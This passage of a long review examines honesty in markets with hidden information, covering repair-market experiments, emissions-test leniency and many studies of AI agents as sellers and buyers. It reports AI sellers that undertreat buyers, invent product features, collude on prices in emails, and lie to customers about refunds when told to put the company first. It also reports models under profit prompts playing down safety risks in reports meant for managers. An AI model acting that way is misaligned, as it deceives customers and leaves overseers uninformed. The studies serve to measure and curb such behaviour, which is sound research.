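Without competition, reputation made buyers more willing to trade but did not make sellers treat them better. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognize a seller may make buyers too trusting. Reputation had a much larger effect in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, but buyers in those experiments always discovered cheating. In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, a buyer with a small problem learned nothing about how the seller would have handled a large one. About a quarter of sellers provided the right repair in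 all 16 rounds, even when no rule, competitor or reputation gave them a reason to.

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller that charges 6 points for a small repair and 8 for a large one earns 4 points on the small repair and 2 on the large one, so it gains by undertreating. If it charged 4 and 8 instead, it would earn 2 points either way and have no reason to cheat. Buyers could therefore look for sellers whose two margins are equal. But when the computer assigned the sellers, sellers chose equal margins only about 4 percent of the time, and even then they gave the large repair to about 40 percent of buyers with small problems. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers did this because they disliked earning less than the buyer, and a needless large repair did not reduce their own profit.

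### Customers who reward cheating

Repeat business makes sellers provide whatever their returning customers want, which may not be honesty. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests by private garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete on price. Most drivers want to pass whether or not their car is clean, and garages hope to keep them as customers for later repairs. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

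Bennett and colleagues found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's age, model, mileage and location. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so an extra rival led garages to pass roughly one in eighty of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect continued up to the sixth rival, and new garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition.

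Bennett and colleagues checked whether denser areas might have cleaner cars, or whether garages there might learn tricks from each other. They looked at 442 test sites run by city governments, universities and utilities, which tested only their own vehicles and had no customers to lose. Having more garages nearby did not make these sites more lenient. Competition also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

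A garage that passes a dirty car in an emissions test deceives the state rather than its customer, the driver, and harms everyone who breathes the exhaust. Like the credit-rating agencies that banks paid before 2008, the garage keeps its customers by misleading someone else, so the prospect of future sales encourages it to cheat.

### GPT-5.1 in the repair market

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the repair experiment with AI agents in place of the students. All the buyers and sellers ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. The model correctly answered questions about the rules before play began. Erlei and Meub gave some sellers no particular aim and told others to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximize the joint payoff of buyer and seller.

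In Erlei and Meub's one-round markets with neither liability nor verifiability, buyers stayed out unless the sellers were instructed to maximize the joint payoff. With liability, every buyer entered the market, whatever the sellers' instructions. They did not test liability in markets that lasted 16 rounds.

Without liability, buyers in the longer markets started trading once prices had fallen, usually within a few rounds. Sellers kept cheating unless they were instructed to consider the buyer.

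| Sellers | Undertreatment, sellers anonymous | Undertreatment, sellers recognizable | Average price, sellers recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated aim | almost 100% | 87% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 3.4 |

One sentence of instruction affected cheating far more than reputation did. The students fell between the extremes because some were honest and others were not, whereas copies of one model with the same instructions behaved much alike. The sellers that maximized the joint payoff charged so little that they lost money, and a business could not run them for long without a subsidy.

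Reputation had opposite effects on buyers' incomes, depending on the sellers' instructions. When sellers were told to maximize their own payoff, making them recognizable cut the buyers' combined income over 16 rounds from 160 points to 55, below the 102 they would have earned by staying out. When sellers had no stated aim, reputation raised buyers' income from 103 to 184.

These income figures are hard to reconcile with the cheating and the prices. A buyer who always gets the small repair has her problem fixed half the time, so at a price of 4 points she gains 1 point on average, less than if she stayed out of the market. In anonymous markets where sellers maximized their own payoff, buyers averaged 2.5 points a round. That could happen if well over half of them had small problems, and then part of the apparent effect of reputation may come from differences in the mix of problems. The undertreatment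 rates are more reliable evidence because they cover only buyers with large problems.

The buyers largely ignored the incentives that the two prices gave a seller. In the one-round markets with verifiability, sellers that maximized their own payoff charged an average of 5 and 9 points, which gave them no reason to cheat, and no buyer approached them. Sellers with no stated aim charged 4 and 7, which made undertreatment more profitable, and every buyer accepted. Buyers were right to avoid the first group, which planned to cheat despite having no reason to, but the second group planned to cheat too.

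### Twelve sellers, some of them the same cheat

A rating system lets buyers draw on everyone's experience, not just their own. Karten and colleagues tested one in a simulated used-car market with twelve seller accounts, twelve AI buyers and 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controlled zero, three, six or nine of the accounts. It advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each account. A seller's rating was the share of its last ten votes that were favorable. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the agent replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

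With three dishonest accounts, the cheat took less than 5 percent of sales revenue. With nine, it took between 10 and 17 percent, depending on which model the buyers ran on. Its share of revenue was much smaller than its share of the accounts, so the buyers must have avoided many of the bad listings. They also bought less, with bids falling from ten a round when there were three dishonest accounts to about six when there were nine. As in Akerlof's market, some of the damage from cheating came from trades that didn't happen.

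Honest sellers kept almost perfect ratings while those of the dishonest accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues told buyers running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash to compare each price with the claimed quality and to check the seller's rating. With six dishonest accounts, these instructions reduced the cheat's share of revenue by about 30 percent, and the buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even. Better use of ratings would not have solved the whole problem, because each replacement account began with a rating of 0.8. A lower starting rating would have made new names less valuable, but it would also have hurt honest newcomers. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences between the models may not mean much.

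### Sellers that do not learn from lost sales

A bad rating can deter cheating only if the seller understands why its sales have fallen. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI sellers that wrote their own product listings and could invent features. The platform could not check the listings and had only customers' complaints to judge them by. Some satisfied customers complained by mistake, so any simple penalty would also hurt honest sellers.

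Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that ignores a normal level of complaints. If r is the seller's rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and D is the share of customers who complain, the rating falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here c sets the overall severity, and τ is the level of complaints the platform allows without penalty, about 7.5 percent. The term λr makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check these sellers' claims less closely and so complain less often when misled. They set λ to 3.6, so the same level of complaints brings a top-rated seller a penalty 4.6 times as large as that for a seller with a rating of zero. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91 percent under a flat penalty with no such allowance.

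The penalty alone barely changed how often the AI sellers invented features. They cut back only when the software also gave them a note after each fall in their rating, advising them to watch their rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have lowered them. The note did not mention honesty. When the sellers kept it in memory for later rounds, the rate of invented features fell by around 60 percentage points for the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note given at the same times had no effect. Explaining in every round that invented features would reduce their sales worked less well than the advice.

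Klein and Leffler assume that a seller compares the profits from honesty and cheating, but the AI sellers in Yang and colleagues' simulation did not do so without prompting. They had only six rounds to learn, and the models were considerably older than the best ones now available. The penalty still protected buyers from sellers that kept lying, because low-rated sellers sold less. However, the simulation assumed that demand falls with a seller's rating, and Karten and colleagues' market shows that AI buyers may respond less reliably.

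### Warranties backed by a deposit

A warranty gives a buyer who discovers she was cheated a reason to act, because she gets paid if she makes a claim, whereas leaving a bad review mainly helps later customers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings alone with ratings plus an optional warranty. The buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the platform set all prices.

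In this market, a seller earned $4 on an honest sale of a good product and $6 by passing off a bad product as good. To offer a warranty on a product it advertised as good, the seller had to put down an $8 deposit. A buyer who found that the product was bad could pay $1 to challenge the seller and receive the deposit, a net gain of $7. The challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If q is the chance that a deceived buyer challenges the seller, a cheating seller earns an average of 6 − 8q dollars. This is less than the honest $4 whenever q is above one quarter, so the warranty can deter cheating even if most deceived buyers never make a challenge.

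| Average of five runs | Ratings alone | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

When Lei and colleagues asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, all of them said they intended to cheat shortly before leaving, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and 63 percent said they intended to return under a new identity. These are stated intentions, not counts of what the sellers did. But human sellers do something similar. A study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, cited by Lei and colleagues, found that negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44 percent before they left the site. A deposit still deters cheating by sellers who are about to leave because they have already handed over the money.

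The warranty was less effective when messages among the sellers described a price war. Deceptive sales then averaged 8 with warranties and 10 without, too small a difference to mean much with five runs. The platform still fixed the prices, so the sellers were reacting to talk of a price war rather than to thinner margins. With ratings alone, every version with messages among the sellers had 7 to 10 deceptive sales, compared with 46 in the original market. Letting sellers communicate may have changed their behavior more than the kind of pressure did.

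### What each check requires of buyers

Klein and Leffler's mechanism is the most demanding for buyers, because they have to turn down prices that are too low to keep a seller honest. Neither people nor AI agents seem inclined to do this. When Dulleck and colleagues' buyers could choose among anonymous sellers, without liability or verifiability, 68 percent of those who traded picked the seller with the lowest price for a large repair. When they could recognize the sellers, 64 percent did. GPT-5.1 buyers concentrated on low-priced sellers even more. In most of the GPT-5.1 markets, a seller with any customers had about three of the four buyers, compared with an average of 1.5 among the students.

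Verifiability also fails if buyers cannot work out from a seller's prices what the seller has an incentive to do. Both the students and the AI agents had trouble with this, although verifiability helped the students somewhat when they could choose between sellers. Ratings require less reasoning, but buyers have to report bad experiences and then avoid sellers with bad records. A warranty can work even if buyers don't avoid those sellers, since a buyer who ignored every rating could still claim the deposit afterwards. But she must be able to prove that the product was not as described, which is easier for a phone with a missing feature than for an unnecessary operation.

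Liability requires almost nothing of buyers before they choose, which may be why it worked for both students and AI agents. In both experiments, however, the software prevented liable sellers from leaving a problem unfixed. A real court has to establish what happened, and Dulleck and colleagues point out that a patient's pain is hard to prove and that a treatment can fail because of something the patient did. Liability can also encourage overtreatment. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and could be sued for doing too little has good reason to order the larger treatment, and the patient may never know that she didn't need it.

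## Whether competing for sales makes AI sellers less honest

Many of the AI sellers in Erlei and Meub's repair market cheated, but every seller had three rivals, so the experiment cannot show whether competition contributed to the cheating.

Competition could make an AI seller less honest in three ways. Its developer might train it on whatever sold best, its owner might instruct it to put profit first, or it might adapt to its rivals while running the business. But a monopolist also wants to sell more, so an experiment that only strengthens the reward for selling does not isolate the effect of competition. The experiment would have to vary the rivals, for instance how many there are, and keep the reward the same.

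### Training on the pitches that win

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the training route on two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between the two pitches and explained their choices. One training method taught the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments.

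El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 other products. They used GPT-4o to check the pitches for misrepresentations of the product, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 18 of 20 sample pitches. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention silicone. The win rate below is how often customers chose the trained model over the untrained one.

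| Model | Training | Win rate | Pitches that misrepresent | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none | | 0.91% | |
| Qwen | preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% | 57% |
| Qwen | pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% | 40% |
| Llama | none | | 2.28% | |
| Llama | preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% | 6% |
| Llama | pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% | 14% |

In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training Llama. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent under the method with the 6.3-point sales gain. The method behind the 14.0 percent rise had a sales gain of 5.9 points. The sales gain is measured from an even split of simulated customers' choices, so it is not an increase in units sold.

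The 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, and all of it comes from one run. El and Zou ran their check three times for each model, and in the other two runs Llama's rate was 2.54 percent both before and after this training.

The false claims were too few to explain the extra sales. Even if each of the three pitches had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, together they would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to the win rate, which rose by almost six. Llama must have improved mainly in other ways. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons.

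A second experiment, in which El and Zou described the simulated customers by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, gives better evidence. Training on pitches and comments raised Llama's misrepresentation rate from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, or about 11 more misleading pitches per thousand, and the rate was higher in every run after training than in any run before it. With the same customers and method, Qwen's win rate rose by 7.75 points while its misrepresentation rate barely changed, so a model can learn to sell more without misrepresenting much more.

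El and Zou always gave customers two pitches to choose from. During training, both came from the same model, so the losing pitch was a rejected draft, not a competitor's offer. A monopolist could train its advertising the same way.

### Instructions to put the company first

A customer-service agent may know both that the company owes a customer money and that the company would rather not pay. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, put 18 models in this position in eight kinds of business, including airline refunds and debt collection. Before each conversation, they asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. They counted lies only when the model had answered correctly, which rules out ignorance of the entitlement.

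Some agents then got a private note about the company's interests, while others got an explicit instruction to lie. The table gives the share of conversations in which selected models made false claims to customers with medium trust.

| Model | Private note only | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 88% |
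| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 86% |

Across all 18 models, the average rate of false claims was about 24 percent with the note and 69 percent with the instruction, compared with about 2 percent or less with neither. However, the note was stronger than an ordinary sales target. In the refund cases, it told the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". It did not mention lying, but it left the agent few honest ways to obey when the customer had a right to the money.

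In Liu and colleagues' study, each conversation involved only one company and the customer could not go elsewhere, so AI agents can deceive customers even without competing against rivals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found deception in one-to-one bargaining. When one side knew more than the other, the better-informed agents scored below the midpoint of an honesty scale for all five models. According to the main judge, they seldom told outright lies but often misled the other side or withheld information. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest of the five, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 almost never lied to customers in Liu and colleagues' study. The newer model may be more honest, but the measures also differ. Liu and colleagues counted false claims, while the bargaining score also penalized silence and true but misleading statements.

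Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models El and Zou used, by rewarding conversations that ended as the company preferred. Lying did not clearly increase, going from 51 percent to 52 percent with one training method and to 50 percent with another. But the margin of error was about eight points either way, so the experiment would have missed a rise as small as the one El and Zou reported. When the training instead rewarded the outcome customers were entitled to, lying fell to 40 percent with one of the methods.

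A milder instruction can affect what a company's own managers hear. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight models review internal reports from a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each report described a possible safety problem and included a reassurance from one of the company's experts. In one, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the threshold for telling the board.

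Some prompts added a paragraph that made profitability the primary objective and warned against both needless alarms and missed risks. The addition raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. The effect ranged from about 21 points for OpenAI's o4-mini to none for Claude Haiku 4.5.

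A follow-up with four models removed the warnings and tried other objectives. A profit objective raised dismissive judgments by 8.3 points, and an instruction to use "sound business judgment" raised them by 7.2 points. An instruction to put safety first had almost no effect. The study counts "sound business judgment" as serving profit, but the phrase does not mention profit, so the models may have been responding to business language in general.

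No customers took part in this experiment, and it provides little evidence about sales talk. It does suggest how a profit instruction could harm customers without deceiving them, since managers cannot knowingly hide a hazard they never hear about. One of the reports, though, concerned the warning label on a bathroom cleaner, which customers would see. The models usually accepted the weaker classification even without the profit instruction, so the instruction could have little effect.

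Two other studies put competition into the prompt. Yang and colleagues told their AI sellers to be honest, and in some versions also pressed them to win the sale or beat a rival. Under that pressure, the rate of invented features ranged from 63 to 80 percent, depending on the model. The sellers saw only some of their products' real features, so they may have been guessing at others. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared models with and without a competitive prompt in debates rather than sales. Aggressive language and exaggerated self-praise appeared mostly with the prompt. These studies come closer to varying competition, but they changed what the models read about their rivals, not how many rivals they had.

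### Vending machine operators who email each other

AI agents also behave dishonestly when nobody has trained or instructed them to beat a rival. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which typically four AI agents run competing vending machine businesses for a year. Each starts with $500, sets its own prices and buys its own stock. The agents can email each other and trade goods or money. They are instructed to run the business profitably, but are neither encouraged to deceive nor discouraged from it.

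Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years and 13 models. They classified 12.6 percent as misaligned, a label that covers false factual claims, manipulation, threats and price-fixing. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails, or roughly one in twelve of all emails, contained false factual claims. Another 21 percent of the misaligned emails involved price-fixing or similar collusion. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that the operators all charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water. Such a deal would make customers pay more without deceiving them. The emails went to rival operators, so they do not show whether the agents were honest with customers.

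It is also unclear how many of the false claims were lies. Most were about past payments or deliveries. The agents could have checked every payment in their bank records, and 73 percent of the false payment claims came within a simulated day of the agent looking at those records. Li and colleagues had another model read the agents' logged reasoning, which was available for 218 of the flagged emails. It confirmed a misaligned intention in 33 of them, mostly cases of collusion, and in none of the 131 with false factual claims. The logs only summarized the agents' reasoning, so they may omit some intentions. The reasoning behind another 69 emails showed knowing misrepresentation that was not evident from the emails themselves.

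An agent's odds of sending a misaligned reply were 65 percent higher if one of the last five emails from the same operator was misaligned. For an agent that would otherwise send such an email 10 percent of the time, the rate would rise to about 15 percent. The odds were also 58 percent higher when the sender was low on stock, but this link was weaker when models from other companies classified the emails.

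The odds of misalignment fell by about 10 percent every 30 days, to roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year. Reputation theory predicts the opposite, because an agent has less future business to protect as the end approaches. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have tested each other early on and then settled into a routine. Bankruptcies could have removed the worst offenders, but they cannot fully explain the decline because the same agents also improved.

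Li and colleagues found no link between an agent's falling revenue and its sending more misaligned emails, a link we would expect if hardship drives sellers to cheat. However, they could test for it on only 196 emails, too few to rule out a large effect.

The same twelve models earned an average of $3,076 when they ran a business alone and $1,447 when they had competitors. Competition cut profits by about half, as economists would expect, but the comparison did not cover honesty.

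### Ten sellers rewriting their descriptions

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers that could mislead buyers and see what worked for their rivals. Ten real data tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and another ten competed to answer questions about Instagram accounts. Each tool had an AI seller whose only goal was to get the tool chosen more often. In every round, the seller could rewrite its tool's description after seeing an example of the tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. AI buyers then chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would have produced an answer.

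They repeated this with sellers running on five different models. In every market, sellers came to promise more kinds of data in their descriptions, including some that the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the average final description contained at most 0.8 claims unsupported by the seller's own example. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average was 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram.

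The Gemini sellers also copied the wording of the most popular tools until buyers could no longer tell the descriptions apart. Buyers then tended to choose by a tool's place in the list. On Amazon, the share of questions answered fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, barely better than the 28 percent expected from choosing at random. As in Akerlof's market, good products lost business, but unlike Akerlof's buyers, these buyers had to pick a tool. With the other four models, buyers got about as many answers as before.

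Sellers can copy only if they have rivals, so competition probably contributed to the collapse. But Tang and colleagues compared different models, not different amounts of competition. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, so the results also do not test Akerlof and Shiller's claim that decent firms have to follow dishonest ones. Sellers faced no penalty for false claims, since the market had no ratings or warranties and every question went to a buyer with no memory of earlier questions.

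Prices were also fixed, as in Lei and colleagues' market. Fixing prices makes it easier to measure the effect of misleading claims, but it rules out the price cuts that undermine honesty in Klein and Leffler's model.

AI sellers may deceive even before they have adapted to rivals. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing in a single round of bidding had deception rates above 84 percent. Explicit permission to deceive led them to make more deceptive claims but did not help them win more often.

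### Whether a simulated seller pursues profit at all

These experiments assume that an AI seller with a reason to make money will try to do so. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, tested that assumption with a hotel seller running on Qwen2.5-14B. The seller earned an average profit of 57.5 when given a standard instruction to pursue its own interest. When given a stronger instruction to seek profit, it asked more questions about the buyer's budget and circumstances but earned only 33.8. The test used just three types of buyer, with two conversations each, which is too few to show that such instructions generally backfire, but enough to show that a seller told to seek profit may not do so effectively.

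Zhu and Chang tested whether two marketplace rules helped buyers and sellers. One stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget, and the other stopped them from forcing optional extras into the package. With three sizes of model, the rules at first seemed to raise the combined gains of buyers and sellers by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8. But the conversations with and without the rules had also used different formats for offers. With the same format in both, the effects were 7.2, −13.9 and 23.8. Zhu and Chang then repeated the four conversations in which the rules had seemed to help most, and the average gain dropped from 229 to 38.

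They recommend four checks for simulations of this kind:

1. A stronger incentive should change the seller's behavior in the expected direction.
2. The conditions should differ only in the thing under test.
3. The effect should be larger than the variation between repeated runs.
4. The results should include the seller's profit and the combined gain as well as the buyer's gain.

The first check weakens the most striking result in El and Zou's main experiment. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, but training had hardly improved its sales, so the rise is poor evidence that models become less honest as they get better at selling. The third check weakens the 14 percent rise in Llama's misrepresentation in the same experiment, which depended on one run out of three. Tang and colleagues' result is stronger, because the buyers' success fell sharply on both Amazon and Instagram and depended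 on what real tools had returned.

Zhu and Chang illustrated the fourth check by replacing the AI seller with simple programs. One program always made the most profitable offer, which already gave the buyer the best combination of room and extras. With this program, the two rules raised buyers' gains by 44.0 but cost sellers 68.5, a combined loss of 24.5. Another program forced buyers to take extras that cost more to supply than they were worth. The rules again gained buyers 44.0 but cost sellers only 25.3, a combined gain of 18.7. Whether the rules did more good than harm therefore depended on how the seller behaved, and the experiments with the AI seller had not established that.

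## Whether AI buyers put an end to hidden fees

Hidden fees depend on buyers who overlook them, and AI assistants that read the whole contract could leave sellers with fewer such buyers. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel model, the effect on hidden fees depends on whether the assistant only warns its user about the fee or also makes it easier to avoid.

### Warning guests and avoiding fees for them

In the example, hotels hide their $20 fee (p̄) as long as the share of naive guests, α, is above e/p̄ = 10/20, or 50 percent, where e is the $10 cost of avoiding the fee. At the start, 80 percent of guests are naive.

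An assistant that only warns its user lowers α but does not change e. If half of the naive guests get such an assistant, α falls to 40 percent. Hotels then reveal a $10 fee on a $90 room, and everyone pays $100.

An assistant that also arranges the taxi and orders the snacks lowers e. If e falls to $1, hotels keep hiding the fee until the share of naive guests drops below the new threshold of 5 percent. The table assumes that every guest who isn't naive has such an assistant.

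| Naive guests | Room rate | Fee | Naive guest pays | Assisted guest bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $84 | $20, hidden | $104 | $85 |
| 40% | $92 | $20, hidden | $112 | $93 |
| 10% | $98 | $20, hidden | $118 | $99 |
| 4% | $99 | $1, revealed | $100 | $100 |

When half of the naive guests adopt assistants, the cost to those adopters falls from $104 to $93. It would have fallen to $85 if hotels had not raised the room rate, so they save $11 instead of $19. Guests who are still naive pay $112 instead of $104. Kosfeld and Schüwer found the same side effect when a campaign educates some buyers, but it lasts much longer when the fee is easy to avoid, because the share of naive guests (α) has to fall much further before hotels give up the fee. On the other hand, guests waste less effort, worth an average of 60 cents each instead of $2.

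A loyal assistant even helps keep hidden fees going. If it can choose between an honest hotel at $100 and a $92 room that comes with $1 worth of trouble, it should book the $92 room.

### Fees that nobody can avoid

An assistant cannot avoid a seller's compulsory fee, but it can compare total prices and send its user to a cheaper seller. Huang and Xiao cite an experiment by Lu, Markovits, Miller and Van Loo (2025) that tested a tool of this kind. Its 1,608 participants bought real gift cards with $15 they had been given. Some saw the full price from the start, while others saw a compulsory fee added partway through the purchase. Revealing the fee late raised the average price people paid for the same card, but the increase levelled off at about 10 percent and never exceeded 13 percent.

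The researchers randomly gave some participants an automated assistant that pointed out and linked to a cheaper offer of the identical card. The assistant cut the number of overpayments by 63 percent. As a result, showing the full price at once became more profitable for sellers than adding the fee late.

Informed buyers left the seller with the hidden fee because they could not get its low headline price without paying the fee, which is the mechanism Shapiro had in mind. But the researchers set the prices, so the experiment cannot show how real sellers would respond when only some customers have an assistant. People who met fees revealed late in the purchase also trusted the platform less, although an outside seller had set the fees, and the assistant reduced their trust somewhat further. A platform could protect its reputation by banning such fees, or by blocking the tools that draw attention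 to them.

### A car rental market with adaptive sellers

In Huang and Xiao's simulation, sellers could respond. AI agents played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies. Each company spent $80 a day on a rental but advertised a rate near $70 and made up the difference with two fees. The first, up to $15, applied if the car came back short of fuel, and only the renter could avoid it, by refueling. The second, up to $12, was for a package of extras the company had preselected. The renter or an assistant could cancel the package online before a deadline stated in the twenty-clause contract.

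Huang and Xiao ran thirty markets for eight periods without assistants, then made copies of each one. One copy continued unchanged. In another, half of the renters got an assistant that could cancel the extras if the renter approved. A third copy had the same assistants, but companies had to keep their old prices and terms. A tenth of the renters had no assistant in any copy, which let Huang and Xiao measure the effect on bystanders.

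The researchers had also made a forecast by running the same experiment with simple programs in place of the AI agents. The programs read, cancelled and refuelled as often as the AI agents had in earlier tests, and the companies followed a pricing tool's advice.

| Effect of assistants, per renter per day | Forecast | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' saving on the first day | $13.80 | $13.30 |
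| Adopters' saving after companies adapted | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the advertised rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Lost fee revenue that companies recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Extra spending by unassisted renters | $3.60 | $0.40 |

Adopters kept about two thirds of their saving, a little more than the 58 percent in the hotel example. Only $5.00 of the $8.70 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from avoiding taxis, which cost $120 a day. Unassisted renters had to take them when they ran out of free time before finishing a booking. This happened on about 15 percent of adopters' days in the markets without assistants and almost never in the markets with them.

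### Why unassisted renters did not pay more

The companies recovered lost fees by raising the daily rate, which everyone pays. In the hotel model, a higher base rate hurts naive guests because the hidden fee stays at its maximum. But the rental companies also cut their fees, and about a fifth of the time a company charged neither fee. The share of rentals on which unassisted renters paid for the extras fell by 30 percentage points. For these renters, the smaller fees roughly offset the higher daily rate.

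Across all thirty markets, the estimated cost is 40 cents, with a margin of error that runs from a saving of 60 cents to a cost of $1.30. That range rules out the forecast of $3.60. The first ten markets alone gave a cost of $1.70, just large enough to distinguish from zero, while the next twenty gave a saving of 30 cents.

The forecast failed because it was wrong about how the companies would behave. Unassisted renters paid $12.70 a day in fees in both versions, but the AI-run companies followed the pricing tool's advice on fees only about a quarter of the time. When Huang and Xiao ran the companies on a different model and kept the same renters and assistants, the companies charged no fees 87 percent of the time.

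In six markets, the companies were told that the pricing tool would set the fees. The share of cases without fees rose from 19 to 89 percent, because the tool stops recommending a fee that many customers avoid. Over the whole run, the assistants' value to their users fell from $10.40 to $5.10 a day. Most of the drop came from assisted renters paying $3.80 more, and the rest from renters in the unassisted copies paying $1.50 less. Assisted hotel guests also lose their subsidy when the fee disappears.

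Across seven versions of the market, unassisted renters tended to do worse where they had been paying more in fees before the assistants arrived. Only two of the seven results differ clearly from zero, so the pattern is only suggestive. The market was also easy for assistants to change. Huang and Xiao calculate that a company without fees could have beaten the others before any assistant existed. The fees were therefore not a deceptive equilibrium of the kind Gabaix and Laibson describe, and their decline is weaker evidence about markets where hiding a fee is stable.

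### Cancellation by phone only

Companies could also make cancelling harder by requiring a phone call, a test meant to keep out software, or a long series of confirmation pages. Without such obstacles, an assistant cancelled the extras in time on 97 percent of rentals, compared with 36 percent for renters on their own. When the company accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted renters succeeded at most 13 percent of the time. Huang and Xiao measured the failure rates for some obstacles and assigned them for others, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact figure. An assistant that could make phone calls might do better.

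If a company makes a fee impossible to escape, the fee is in effect compulsory. An AI assistant that has this information before booking can compare total prices and choose another company, so making a fee inescapable works best when customers find out after they have signed.

*Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) cites research on companies that make subscribers call a hotline and wait on hold to cancel, or that bury the cancellation link. It also describes businesses using lawsuits and technical barriers to keep shopping assistants off their sites. According to the paper, these assistants pose a new threat to sellers because software can visit every site and compare final prices even for small purchases, whereas nobody would hire a human agent to save a few dollars on groceries.

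Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction that stopped Perplexity's AI tool from buying things for users on Amazon's site. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, a federal appeals court lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place in September. The decision removes one legal obstacle for now, but it does not oblige any company to accept cancellations from software. Van Loo favors laws that go further and require dominant businesses to give such tools the data they need. California's 2018 privacy law is a partial precedent, since it entitles consumers to their own data in a form that other software can read.

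### Renters who read the contract

Huang and Xiao's simulated renters opened a company's terms on 82.5 percent of days. Researchers who tracked real shoppers online found that between 0.1 and 1 percent opened a licence agreement. Huang and Xiao had decided in advance to count so much reading against their simulation. Both models they tried failed this test, and they continued under a fallback rule, describing the renters as readers who fail to act on what they read.

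This limits what we can learn about deception from the simulation. A renter who has read about the extras and then misses the deadline has no false belief about the fee, although she may have been too confident that she would remember. She is more like the bank customers who knew about overdraft charges but forgot a bill than like a naive hotel guest. The simulation is therefore a better test of how assistants affect avoidable charges than of how they affect hidden ones.

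The simulation may also make advice look too effective. Assistants that could only advise got the extras cancelled in time on 93 percent of rentals, almost as many as assistants that could cancel for the renter, because the simulated renters carried out plans they had approved. Real renters who ignore the small print may also ignore a reminder. The $3.70 from completed bookings is doubtful for a similar reason, since it depends on how often a language model fails to finish a booking.

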